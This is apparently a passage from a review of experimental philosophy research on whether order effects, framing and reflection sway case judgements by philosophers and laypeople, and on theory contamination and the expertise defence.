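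Going by the published figures, the study would very probably have detected a halving of the order effect on Switch, whether from reflection or from being a philosopher, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a fifth. In the equal ratings, the order effect was slightly smaller among philosophers than among other academics, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that neither training nor a short period of reflection comes close to removing the effect, and weaker evidence that they make no difference at all. The minimum reflection time was only fifteen seconds, so longer reflection needs separate experiments.

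### Experts on the very question

A philosopher who works on logic may have no considered view about trolley problems, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked the philosophers about their background. On trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 77% said they knew the issues, 20% regarded themselves as experts, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect than other philosophers.

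If anything, the order of the cases seemed to affect ethics specialists more than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. But the comparison included only 99 ethics specialists, the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. The results make it hard to believe that specialists are nearly immune to order effects, but they don't show that specialists are more susceptible than other philosophers.

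The same participants also faced a well-known puzzle about risk, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities choose one of two programmes. One is certain to save 200 people, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Different versions describe these same outcomes as either lives saved or deaths. In the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths, but only 32% did when it was about lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

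This is a framing effect, a difference caused by wording, but there was also an order effect. When participants then saw a similar problem in the opposite wording, their choices shifted towards those people made under the first wording. A philosophical response would have been to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent. Again, participants who claimed expertise in the subject did no better.

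On a more charitable account, respondents read "200 people will be saved" as meaning that at least 200 will be, and "600 people will die" as meaning that at least 600 will. The sure programme is then better in the first wording than in the second, so it is sensible to change one's choice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers to the second problem as strongly as answers to the first, and that experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact.

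### What happened to the principles

The 2015 study did not replicate the most alarming result of 2012, a 16-point shift in philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect depending on which case they saw first. In 2015, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% did after seeing Push or Drop first. This small difference is in the opposite direction to the one the rationalisation hypothesis predicts, and its margin of error excludes a shift as large as the one found in 2012.

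The later study left out the drunk drivers and life vests, added the problems about risk, and told half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original, since they saw Push, were not told to reflect, and did not know of earlier experiments on philosophers. Among them, 55% endorsed the doctrine in one order and 54% in the other, but with so few people the study could have missed a real difference of 16 points.

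There was still some sign that cases can influence principles. The philosophers also answered a separate question about whether harming one person to help several is better, worse or the same when the harm is face to face. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push, where the harm involves a shove. The two groups saw different cases, so this isn't an order effect. Someone who has just imagined the shove has a reason to answer differently, although a settled view on the general question shouldn't depend on which case they have just seen.

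On current evidence, order changes philosophers' verdicts about cases, but it is uncertain whether this change also affects their principles. Kauppinen sees the failed replication as grounds for optimism because it suggests that philosophers don't simply base their principles on the verdicts they have just given.

### Other tests on moral philosophers

Kauppinen also objects that the studies asked the wrong question. Moral philosophers mostly use trolley cases to decide what is permissible, and a person can think two actions equally impermissible while thinking one of them worse. He describes a study by Alex Wiegmann, Joachim Horvath and Karina Meyer that avoids this problem. They asked professional ethicists whether it was acceptable to push one person off a footbridge to save nine. When this case came first, 32% said yes. Other ethicists first saw a complicated case called Six Options,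 in which pushing one person was one of several ways to save the nine and every alternative would lead to more deaths. Of these, 49% accepted pushing there, and 55% then accepted it in the simple case.

So order can also affect verdicts of permissibility and the verdict on pushing, which had hardly changed in the earlier studies. Kauppinen attributes the approval in Six Options to a decoy. He says that pushing one person looks good beside an option to drop two through a trapdoor, and that nobody can compare six options by intuition. He thinks ethicists should refuse to form snap verdicts about such cases, as most of them already do. That may be good advice, but it doesn't cover the simple case that came afterwards, in which a majority accepted pushing without a decoy.

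In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann studied a wider range of biases. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each containing a different framing effect, and randomly assigned people to versions that should raise or lower agreement with a moral claim. The experiment bears on the more general question of whether philosophical training protects people from irrelevant influences. It didn't test order effects, because the scenarios always came in the same order.

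Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups. The effect was larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The problem about risk produced the largest effect and was the only scenario that, on its own, clearly affected philosophers. In another scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise that will divert it towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should make the noise when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed, but philosophers showed no significant difference.

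Horvath and Wiegmann think philosophers have a real advantage in such cases, but acknowledge that this one result would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. Even if the advantage is real, it helps practising philosophers only a little, because nobody could have predicted which biases training would remove.

### Why philosophers didn't give their usual answer

Any order effect is odd among people who have known the cases for years, and Rini builds an objection on this in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*. A layperson has to work out an answer to Switch, while a philosopher can remember one. In a later exchange with Schwitzgebel, Rini gave the example of asking Peter Singer, who has written about global poverty for decades, whether it is consistent to save a drowning child in front of you but give nothing to the distant poor. It would be very strange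 if Singer had to stop and think. Even if his view was biased when he first formed it, the order of today's questions should not change what he remembers.

Rini considers four reasons why philosophers might not have reported a remembered answer. Some may not really have been experts, and some may have answered too carelessly to recognise the cases. Others may never have settled on an answer and picked one only because the questionnaire required one. She cites a survey in which fewer than half of professional philosophers gave a plain answer about the trolley case, while the rest chose responses such as leaning one way or denying that there is a fact of the matter. Finally, some philosophers' answers may change from one occasion to another.

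Rini argues that only the last possibility threatens the use of case judgements, and only if the philosophers are unaware of it. Someone who knows that her judgement about trolley cases wavers will not base a theory on it. Some evidence suggests that people can tell when their judgements are unstable. Jennifer Cole Wright found in 2010 that order had less effect on laypeople's judgements about cases when they were more confident in them.

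In a 2015 reply, Schwitzgebel argues that few participants in the 2012 study were likely to be impostors, because it recruited philosophers mainly through heads of department, and that median response times of 40 and 34 seconds are reasonable for a short scenario. He and Cushman had seen an early version of Rini's paper and designed the second study partly to answer it. That study included questions about familiarity and stability, and instructions to reflect. Philosophers who claimed stable opinions shifted as much as the others, so he concludes that they were poor judges of how stable their opinions were.

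Rini was not persuaded, because few professionals like to describe their opinions as "unstable" on a questionnaire. Some of those who claimed stability may have meant only that they had worked on the topic and held a general position. This is a fair point, and it may also explain why the result differs from that of Wright, who asked how confident people were in each judgement. Rini proposes asking the same philosophers about the same cases on two occasions, recording their confidence each time, and letting them answer "not sure". Reversing the order on the second occasion would show directly whether the people who change their judgements are the ones who say they might.

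It would also show how many people change their answers. In 2012 the share of philosophers who rated the pair equally differed by 19 percentage points between the two orders, so at least 19% would have answered differently in the other order. The proportion could be higher if some people shift in the opposite direction, but the results are compatible with most philosophers being unaffected. In Sarnoff's card experiment, too, a minority of people produced most of the order effect.

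Schwitzgebel accepts this but doesn't find it very comforting. If one verdict in five is unstable and a theory rests on five verdicts, the chance that all five are stable is only about a third, assuming they are independent. A philosopher also can't easily tell by introspection whether she belongs to the unaffected majority.

### Learning from the first case

Horne and Livengood distinguish updating effects from genuine ordering effects. The participants rated each case as it came, so a harsher rating of Switch after Push could be an updating effect, reflecting something they learned from Push.

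Schwitzgebel grants that this is a problem for most studies of laypeople, but he thinks experts are unlikely to have learned anything from two short, familiar cases that would justify changing their minds about whether the cases are equivalent. This is plausible for the 77% who knew the issues, though being reminded of Push might still make someone reconsider a hasty verdict on Switch.

His other reply has weakened since. He points out that participants gave their opinion of the Doctrine of the Double Effect after seeing every case, so the 2012 shift in endorsement was a genuine ordering effect even by Horne and Livengood's definition. But that shift did not appear again in 2015. The well-replicated effect is on the ratings participants gave along the way, to which Horne and Livengood's objection applies. A study could easily address this by asking participants to rate both cases again at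 the end. If the two groups had merely learned the same things in a different order, their final ratings should agree.

*Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* also argues that if order effects discredit moral intuition, they discredit perception, memory and testimony too, since these are also sensitive to order, and few people would give those up. Schwitzgebel answers that what matters is the size and frequency of the effects. A slight error in judging the loudness of a second sound does little harm, whereas in the moral cases he and Cushman had tried, order typically moved opinion by 10 to 20 percentage points. His principle seems right, but a few types of moral dilemma are a small basis for comparing moral judgement with perception in general.

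Horne and Livengood doubt that reading two scenarios has any lasting effect on a professional's beliefs, and infer that the order effect found in experiments hardly matters to philosophy. Schwitzgebel shares their doubt but disagrees with the inference. He worries that a philosopher may lean one way on Monday and the other on Thursday, for reasons she would not accept as relevant, and then write down whichever verdict she happens to hold at the time.

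### Cases without an argument around them

Kauppinen's main objection is that the experiments took the cases out of the setting in which philosophers know how to use them. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed Switch to test the claim that one may never do harm to prevent a greater harm. A reader who knows this also knows which other cases are relevant and what would follow from each answer. The philosophers in the studies saw a case about a runaway boxcar on a screen, with nothing at stake and without knowing why they were being asked. Telling them to reflect may not help, since they don't know what to reflect on.

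He adds his own explanation of the order effect. Trolley cases involve several real moral reasons that conflict, such as the reason to save more people and the reason not to harm someone against his will. When people see Push first, the reason against harming becomes vivid and stays vivid when they judge Switch, where their verdict is weak enough for it to change. When they see Switch first, the reason to save more people becomes vivid, but their verdict against pushing is too strong for it to change. On this account, people respond to good reasons but briefly weigh them badly, and they can correct the mistake by comparing a wider range of cases, as specialists do in their published work.

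The explanation fits the main pattern, but so does Schwitzgebel and Cushman's idea that people try to be consistent. Adding a third case could distinguish the two explanations. If participants saw Push, then a case about rescuing either one person or five, and then Switch, the rescue case should make the reason to save more people vivid again. On Kauppinen's account, this would soften the verdict on Switch, but participants would still want to be consistent with their verdict on Push.

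Relying on strong verdicts and treating weak ones with caution raises a difficulty. Kauppinen describes the permissibility of flipping the switch as the weak verdict of the pair, and order affects it more than the other. But this verdict is also the standard counterexample to the view that one may never kill one person to save several. If philosophers should give weak verdicts little weight, they have less evidence against that view than they supposed.

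Kauppinen also emphasises that philosophy is social. Critics will soon demand that a philosopher who publishes an eccentric verdict identify a relevant difference between the cases, and non-specialists often defer to people who have worked on such cases for years. Criticism should remove errors that vary from person to person, but it is less effective against an error that everyone shares. Kauppinen introduces Switch before Push, and if most teachers do the same, the whole profession could agree on a contrast that looks smaller to people who meet the cases in the other order. He thinks it highly unlikely that this explains the usual verdict on Switch. A survey of how philosophers first met the cases would help to settle the question.

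He acknowledges that his defence leaves him doubting that any experiment could test expertise with cases, and he suggests relying instead on one's own judgement of a philosopher's work, or on peer review. But experimenters could supply the theoretical setting fairly easily by presenting each case inside a page of argument about a stated principle. They could then vary the order and see whether the effect shrinks. Rini pointed out to him that this setting might distort judgements in another way, because a philosopher who knows what is at stake for her theory has a motive to judge the case in the way that supports it.

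Schwitzgebel agrees that the laboratory setting is artificial and that two studies from one team are far from decisive. He and Cushman say they do not expect the leading authorities on trolley cases to change their verdicts with the order of the cases, but they found no level of expertise at which the effect disappeared.

### How unstable case judgements are in general

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, argued in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) that a few striking effects could give a misleading impression of case judgements as a whole. He reviewed the later evidence and concluded that verdicts about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable overall, contrary to early experiments suggesting that they varied with people's backgrounds and with trivial features of the situation.

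A 2013 study reported that philosophers judge a case differently when it is about "you" rather than someone else, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in philosophers or laypeople. In the 2015 trolley study, only 2% of participants rated Switch as worse than Push or Drop. Order changed how far apart participants rated the cases, and often whether they rated them differently at all, but it almost never reversed the ranking.

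Even so, the order effect on Switch appeared in both of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies and was fairly large in the second. Both findings can be true, because philosophers don't choose their cases at random. They look for cases in which considerations that normally go together support opposite verdicts, and a verdict is easiest to change when those considerations are nearly balanced. A philosopher can therefore trust most of her case judgements and still have reason to check her judgement about Switch by considering the other case first.

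## Experiments that make people think longer

When experiments show that order or wording sways judgements about cases, many philosophers reply that philosophy relies on considered judgements, whereas people filling in a questionnaire give whatever verdict comes to mind first. They conclude that the faults of quick answers do not threaten philosophy. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, call this the reflection defence. Kauppinen's 2007 version contrasts "surface" intuitions with the "robust" ones that competent and careful users of a concept would have in suitable conditions.

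Those who use the defence disagree about how much reflection it requires. On an undemanding view, a judgement is reflective if the person paid attention and made an effort. Kauppinen requires more. He thinks one can find out what people really think only by talking with them, varying the example, drawing out implications and clearing up misunderstandings, which no questionnaire can do. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig counts a judgement as reflective only if it rests purely on the person's grasp of the concepts involved.

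Kneer and colleagues doubt that philosophers meet these higher standards. When Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified true belief is not always knowledge, he used a story about a man with ten coins in his pocket. Neither he nor his readers compared the story with other cases before judging it. Kneer and colleagues also warn against defining reflection so that a biased judgement can't count as reflective, because the defence would then be true by definition.

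They therefore tested the thin version, which claims that reflection changes people's answers to a case and that the change is towards the orthodox answer, the one most philosophers give. An experiment can check both claims without settling whether the orthodox answer is right.

### Four cases and four ways to encourage reflection

In the first case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know what time it is. In the second, Kate has revised for a history exam but goes blank when asked what year Queen Elizabeth died. She answers 1603 without much conviction, and is correct. Many people say she knew the date but don't say she believed it, while most philosophers hold that knowing something requires believing it.

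In the third case, a vice-president of a film studio tells its head that a new policy will raise profits and also make the films artistically better or, in another version, worse. The head replies that he doesn't care about the art, and the prediction comes true. People are more likely to say he knew the films would get worse than to say he knew they would get better, a difference that few philosophers would defend. The last case comes from Saul Kripke. John has learned that someone called Gödel proved a famous theorem, but Gödel's friend Schmidt really proved it. Nearly all philosophers think that when John says "Gödel", he still refers to Gödel. In earlier studies, between 25% and 40% of Americans thought he refers to Schmidt.

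Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of getting participants to reflect. One group had to wait 40 or 60 seconds before answering, about twice as long as a leisurely reading takes, and the instructions encouraged them to read slowly and carefully and to think about possible variations on the case. A second group expected double pay for the "right" answer, though everyone in the group was paid double. A third knew in advance that they would have to explain their answer in detail, and a fourth first solved a mathematical puzzle meant to start them thinking analytically. A control group just read the case and answered.

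| Case | Participants | Effect of encouraging reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | 179 | None significant |
| Stopped clock, repeated with money and reasons only | 264 | Money made more people say that Wanda knows the time |
| Kate's exam | 385 | None significant |
| Film studio | 701 | None significant |
| Gödel and Schmidt | 274 | None significant, though all four methods slightly favoured Schmidt |

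The only clear change, in the repeated clock experiment, was away from the orthodox answer. In the first experiment, money and reasons had both seemed to push people towards that answer, so the difference between the two experiments may be due to chance. People who took longer did not answer differently from people who were quick. Overall, neither did people who said on a questionnaire that they liked analytic thinking. In the clock case, the correlation between liking analytic thinking and giving the orthodox answer was about −0.1 across the two samples combined, which is tiny and in the wrong direction for the defence.

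The first clock experiment had about 36 people in each group, so a comparison with the control group would reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. Kneer and colleagues accept that they could have missed small effects, but argue that small effects wouldn't be enough to save the defence. In the control groups for Kate's exam, more than 80% said that she knew the date and about 30% said that she believed it. Reflection would have to close most of this 50-point gap to bring these people into line with philosophers.

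This reply is good, but the published tests are poorly suited to it. For Kate's exam and the film studio, the orthodox view predicts that reflection will narrow the gap between two kinds of answer, but the reported tests check whether reflection raised or lowered the answers overall. If reflection had made people more willing to say that the studio head knew about the improvement and less willing to say that he knew about the harm, the two changes could have cancelled out. The clock and Gödel experiments do not have this problem because each has a single orthodox answer.

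Reflection can also change people's minds without changing the percentages. If it leads ten people in a hundred to decide that Wanda knows the time and another ten to decide that she doesn't, the totals will be the same as without reflection. The experiments therefore show that reflection did little to increase agreement on these cases, but not that each person would have given the same verdict either way.

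### Whether reflective people are less easily swayed

The evidence on whether reflection protects verdicts from irrelevant influences is mostly about reflective people rather than reflection itself. Weinberg, Alexander and colleagues (2012), in *Restrictionism and Reflection*, argue that considered judgements can be sensitive to the same kinds of influence as quick ones, though perhaps in slightly different ways. As Kneer and colleagues summarise this and related work, people with a high need for cognition and people who did well on reflection tests were no less affected than others by things such as the order of the cases or the font.

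A reflection test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. *Tell Us What You Really Think* gives an example: if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? Many people think of first place, but the answer is second. People who do well on such tests tend to answer some philosophical questions differently from other people. For instance, they are more likely to deny that Wanda knows the time.

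Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-philosophy order effects and correlations across samples*, tested whether reflection causes these verdicts or is only correlated with them. In a preregistered experiment, people from three online recruitment services and a university judged ten thought experiments about knowledge, morality and the mind, and took a reflection test either before or after. If resisting the test's tempting answers makes people more reflective, and being more reflective produces the orthodox verdicts, taking the test first should have changed the verdicts. It didn't, although some familiar correlations appeared again, including the one between reflection and verdicts about accidentally true beliefs.

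Instead, judging the cases seemed to influence reflection, since people who judged them first did better on the reflection test. An earlier version of the paper, *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations* (2023), reports that this happened only among participants who passed checks on the quality of their answers. Finding the effect only after excluding people is a reason for some caution. But careless answers could easily hide a real effect, and one of the four sources of participants supplied up to 18 times as many low-quality respondents as the others.

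Other traits might explain the correlations. In Byrd's earlier *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, which covered 1,299 people, most links between reflection test scores and philosophical views disappeared after he controlled for factors such as numeracy, personality and philosophical training. A person who is good with numbers and has taken a philosophy course may do well on the test and also know the textbook answer about the clock.

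But Byrd's result doesn't hold for every kind of belief. *Revisiting the Relationship between Individual Differences in Analytic Thinking and Religious Belief* found the usual link between analytic thinking and religious disbelief only when the reflection test came first. The test may have influenced what some people then said about religion. A reflection test only mildly encourages thought, so a null result can mean either that reflection doesn't change people's verdicts or that they didn't reflect any more than usual.

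### Did anyone actually think harder?

The same doubt applies to Kneer and colleagues. They answer that, counting earlier studies, eight ways of inducing or measuring reflection have now failed to support the defence. But they did not use questions with known answers to test whether their four methods made people reason better. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, ran that kind of test on similar methods with 3,667 adults in the UK.

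Everyone answered five questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. One gave the premises that all living things need water and that roses need water, and asked whether it follows that roses are living things, which it doesn't. About 200 people took part in each condition. The table gives the average scores for the main conditions, calculated from the published distributions.

| Condition | Average correct out of 5 |
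|---|---|
| Control groups | 2.24 |
| Answer within 5 seconds | 1.53 |
| Wait at least 10 seconds | 2.22 |
| Wait at least 20 seconds | 2.28 |
| Instruction to rely on reason, not emotion | 2.25 |
| Payment for each correct answer | 2.53 |
| Written explanation of each answer | 2.55 |
| Short training on three common errors | 2.75 |
| Longer training on the same errors | 3.17 |

Waiting made no difference, even though these questions have correct answers that people can find with a little thought. Money and explanations helped slightly, but only the training made a sizeable difference. In the longer version of the training, people tried three trick questions, read why the tempting answers were wrong and summarised what they had learned. These exercises resembled the test, so they may have taught people to recognise a type of trick question rather than to reflect in general.

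This makes the null results on philosophical cases less surprising. Kneer and colleagues used longer delays, but offering money and asking for reasons, as they did, resemble methods that barely improved answers to logic puzzles. Their experiments are good evidence that asking people to take a little more care won't lead them to adopt the philosophers' view, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if people actually thought harder.

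Isler and Yilmaz also show why researchers shouldn't just ask people how reflective they were. Telling people to rely on reason didn't change their scores, but it raised their own ratings of how much they had relied on it by almost one standard deviation. Across the experiment, self-reported reflection correlated with the actual score at only 0.40. This may be why Kneer and colleagues, who used a self-description, found no link between reflection and the orthodox answer to the clock case, while Byrd, who used a test, did find one.

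### Second thoughts about false headlines

In 2020 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook reported that thinking improves people's judgement of whether political headlines are true. Their 1,635 participants first judged each headline in a hurry while doing a memory task. They then judged it again with no time limit or distraction. People believed false headlines less the second time, but their belief in true ones did not fall in the same way.

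The considered answers were more accurate than the hurried ones, but the gap between the political camps was about the same in both. There was no sign that people used the extra time to defend headlines that suited their politics.

However, the hurried answers were worse than people's normal ones. A separate group that judged each headline once, without pressure, also believed the false headlines less than the hurried participants did. Isler and Yilmaz found the same with their puzzles. When people answered within five seconds and then reconsidered, their average score rose from 1.65 to 2.12, but this was no better than the control groups' 2.24, so reconsidering only made up for the harm done by haste. A reader who takes enough time to judge a headline properly may avoid a mistake, but these experiments don't show that thinking for another minute would help.

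Kneer and colleagues suggest why reflection might correct such mistakes without changing verdicts about philosophical cases. When someone says "first place" in the running puzzle, the answer is wrong by her own standards, and she will see this if she pictures the race. She has nothing comparable to check her answer against when she says that Wanda knows the time, so further thought mostly gives her reasons for that answer. This would also fit Tesser's finding that thinking about someone, without new information, makes a first impression more extreme.

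The suggestion is plausible, although the experiments on the four cases didn't measure what people thought about while they waited. It also allows for exceptions, since someone may not have noticed that her verdict contradicts a principle she holds. *The Effects of Reflective Reasoning on Philosophical Dilemmas* describes an experiment in which people read scenarios that each put forward a philosophical position, such as mind-body dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct. Those who first did a reflective thinking task were more sceptical of the positions than those who didn't, though the effect depended on the topic. People may find more to fault in a general position than in a verdict about one clock.

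### Giving people an argument to think about

In most of these experiments, participants had extra time but no new material. In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave participants an argument to consider. The participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, in secret and using contraception, and judged whether this was morally acceptable. Before judging, they read either a strong or a weak argument that it was. The strong argument was that people's disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, a reason that doesn't apply when there will be no child. The weak one was that the act adds to the amount of love in the world.

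Some participants could answer straight away, and others had to wait two minutes. The quality of the argument made little difference to those who answered straight away, but among those who waited, people who had read the strong argument judged the act more acceptable than people who had read the weak one. The delay made verdicts depend more on how good the argument was, as one would hope from reflection, and did not push everyone towards approval.

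If this is right, the effect of a delay depends on what people have to think about. An experiment that compares a delay with no delay, without giving participants an argument, might find no effect even though they could have used the time well if they had been given one. But the result comes from one scenario and one pair of arguments, chosen because most people condemn the act and have trouble saying why. Two minutes might not have the same effect with an argument about abortion, where most people have heard the main points before.

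The same paper's other study, which is less reliable, found that people who took a reflection test first were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, concludes that the evidence linking reflection to such judgements is much less consistent than the usual citations suggest.

### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

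Thinking about reasons can also make judgements worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it, while a control group just rated them. The average correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the control group and 0.11 for the students who listed reasons. In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

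Wilson and Schooler propose that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which aren't always the ones that matter, and then adjust their opinion to fit the list. Someone who enjoyed the taste of a jam may write down that it is lumpy and then rate it lower for that reason. Agreement with experts is only a rough measure of accuracy here, because a student who prefers a cheap jam isn't mistaken about what she likes. But if listing reasons had helped students uncover their real preferences, it would be odd for their ratings to move so far from those of both the experts and the students who simply tasted the jam.

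Isler and Yilmaz's participants did slightly better when they had to explain their answers, so giving reasons isn't harmful in general. In a logic puzzle, the reasons a person can state are the ones that decide the answer, and writing them down can reveal a gap in the reasoning. When people judge jam, much of what decides their judgement is hard to state. Judgements about cases could resemble either. Asking for reasons before a verdict is one of the most common ways to make participants reflect, but a philosopher who thinks that people recognise knowledge without being able to define it should be wary of this method.

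### "Be fair" and "consider the opposite"

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared two instructions, using the materials from the earlier experiment on capital punishment. They asked one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told the other group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

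Asking students to be fair had no detectable benefit. They still rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted, much like students given no special instruction. Students who imagined the opposite result did not show this bias. The request for fairness probably failed because most people already think they are being fair, so it gave them nothing new to do. Imagining the opposite result makes people apply the same standard to both studies and lets them notice if their rating would have changed.

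Isler and Yilmaz's instruction to rely on reason failed similarly, changing what people said about their thinking but not their answers. Their training worked better and, like "consider the opposite", directed attention to a particular error. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to think of arguments on both sides, a more detailed instruction than "be fair", but it didn't noticeably reduce the order effect. Telling them to ask themselves, "Would I say this if I had seen the other case first?" would be closer to the 1984 instruction.

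No single experiment has varied all these things together, so any account of what makes reflection work is partly guesswork. In the experiments where it worked, people had a way to discover that their first answer was wrong, a new argument whose quality they could assess, or an instruction to make a particular comparison. When they were given only more time or a general request to think carefully, their answers usually stayed much the same.

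### Seconds, minutes and years

The delays in these experiments ranged from ten seconds to two minutes. That is long enough to reread a story or notice a trick, but a philosopher who works on knowledge may spend years considering new cases, hearing objections and finding conflicts among her own views. Someone who gives the same verdict on the stopped clock after 40 seconds as after ten might well change it during a degree. The null results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that participants would agree with philosophers if they slowed down, but they are hardly any evidence against the value of long study.

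The defence also can't simply assume that long study improves judgement. Philosophers' agreement about the clock case doesn't show that it does, because people who found the orthodox answer obvious may have been more likely to stay in philosophy. The trolley experiments give some direct evidence on order effects, and it isn't encouraging, since the philosophers who took part still showed these effects after years of training.

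A teaching experiment gives some idea of what happens when people think for longer than a short delay but for much less than a career. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported on 1,332 students in large philosophy classes, each assigned to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The students had met new arguments, heard their classmates' opinions and perhaps guessed their teachers', so we can't tell how much of the change came from reflection.

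## The worry that theory contaminates judgement

A philosophy class teaches students theories as well as arguments, and a theory can change how a case strikes them afterwards. This is a problem because philosophers use judgements about cases to test theories. Theory contamination occurs when someone's commitment to a theory shapes the judgements that should test it. Suppose Ada comes to believe that the right act is always the one that maximises well-being, and for that reason stops thinking it wrong for the surgeon to kill a visitor for his organs. Her new judgement agrees with the theory but gives nobody a further reason to accept it.

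People who have thought longest about a subject usually hold a theory about it, so the most practised judges may also be the most contaminated by it. Holyoak and Simon's libel experiment gives some reason to expect this, because students' opinions of separate arguments moved into line with their verdict within a single session. A philosopher who has defended a theory for twenty years has had much longer for her judgements to shift in the same way.

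### Who makes the best witness

Pust and Goldman (1998), in *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence*, ask how a case judgement can be evidence. They hold that a type of mental state is a basic source of evidence "only if its tokens reliably indicate the truth of their contents". Memory, for example, would meet this condition if most of what people seem to remember happened. They treat case judgements as evidence about the judge's own concept, by which they mean a psychological structure. When Ben says that Wanda, who read the stopped clock, doesn't know the time, he gives evidence about what his concept of knowledge covers.

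In *Intuition and Its Critics*, Stich and Tobia explain why people's verdicts might reliably reflect their concepts. Having a concept tends to produce verdicts that fit it, much as a speaker's unconscious grammar makes a badly formed sentence sound wrong. It is harder to explain why verdicts would track facts outside people's heads, such as what knowledge or moral permissibility really is, and Pust and Goldman doubt that they do. Stich and Tobia think this doubt is too hasty, since for most of human history nobody could explain how perception worked either.

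According to McBain's *The Role of Theory Contamination in Intuitions* (1999), Pust and Goldman also prefer ordinary inquirers to trained ones as sources of evidence. The preference makes sense if verdicts are evidence about concepts. Suppose Ben has the ordinary concept of knowledge but has become convinced that knowledge is just true belief from a reliable source. If he now uses his theory to decide whether someone who reads a clock knows the time, his answers are evidence about his theory rather than his concept. A linguist has a similar reason to consult ordinary speakers about a sentence instead of consulting a colleague who has published a theory of its grammar.

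McBain objects that contamination is unavoidable. If he is right, the judgements of ordinary inquirers are contaminated too. Tobia found that theists and atheists differ in how strong they find arguments in the philosophy of religion, a result he and Stich mention. This fits McBain's view, since many people who have never studied philosophy hold a view about God. But people could also become theists because they find the arguments strong.

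McBain nevertheless thinks that intuitions can be evidence, provided they come from experts. Preferring experts is compatible with the worry about contamination, because a theory can also improve a judgement. A doctor who knows anatomy sees a fracture in an X-ray where a layperson sees a grey smudge. The philosopher Paul Churchland made this point about perception in general, and Schroer and Schroer apply it to judgements about cases in *Two potential problems with philosophical intuitions*. Verdicts shaped by a true theory may be more accurate than verdicts shaped by no theory. They still can't be neutral evidence for that theory, because we would have to know it was true before we could know that it had improved them.

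Whose judgements to rely on therefore depends partly on what the judgements are for. Someone who wants to describe the ordinary concept of knowledge has good reason to follow Pust and Goldman and ask people who have no theory of it. Experts might be more helpful for finding out what knowledge itself is, but only if their theories are roughly right, which is usually the point in dispute.

### When untrained people answer a different question

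Asking people who have no theory also has a drawback, because they may misunderstand what they are judging. Schroer and Schroer call an intuition "muddled" if it is really about something other than the topic. Their main example is determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A researcher defines determinism and asks whether people could be morally responsible if it were true. Some participants will confuse it with fatalism, the view that things turn out the same whatever anyone does. Others will imagine that people's wishes have no effect on their actions, or will think the question is whether society may lock up dangerous people. Their answers may be sensible answers to those other questions.

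Schroer and Schroer base this on years of teaching beginners, who regularly make such mistakes. They think specialists are much less likely to make them, simply because specialists have met the relevant distinctions many times. They don't claim that training does more than this, and someone who understands the question can still give the wrong answer.

It is hard to clear up confusions without adding a theory. A teacher has to choose which distinctions to explain, and one who believes that determinism rules out responsibility may regard her opponents' favourite distinctions as irrelevant. Researchers could instead ask control questions and exclude people who misunderstand. One early survey on knowledge excluded participants in this way if they took "knowing" to mean feeling certain. But Schroer and Schroer doubt that many participants would pass a set of questions long enough to catch every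 likely confusion.

They accept that some cases need little background. The stopped clock is probably one of them, since a clear majority of laypeople in many cultures agree with philosophers about similar cases. Confusion is more likely in surveys about free will than in surveys about Wanda.

### Whether training improves verdicts

Many philosophers go further than Schroer and Schroer and claim that training makes verdicts more reliable. According to this expertise defence, experiments on undergraduates don't undermine philosophy, just as laypeople's mistakes about motion don't undermine physics.

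Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) reply in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that this is an empirical claim and that nobody has given good evidence for it. Psychologists who study expertise have found that years of practice greatly improve judgement in some fields, such as chess, but not in others, such as psychiatry and stockbroking. Skill in one field often doesn't carry over to neighbouring ones. Practice seems to work best where people get quick and reliable feedback, as chess players do when they misjudge a position and lose the game. It is hard to say what the feedback would be in philosophy, where a student who says that Wanda knows the time finds out only that her teacher disagrees.

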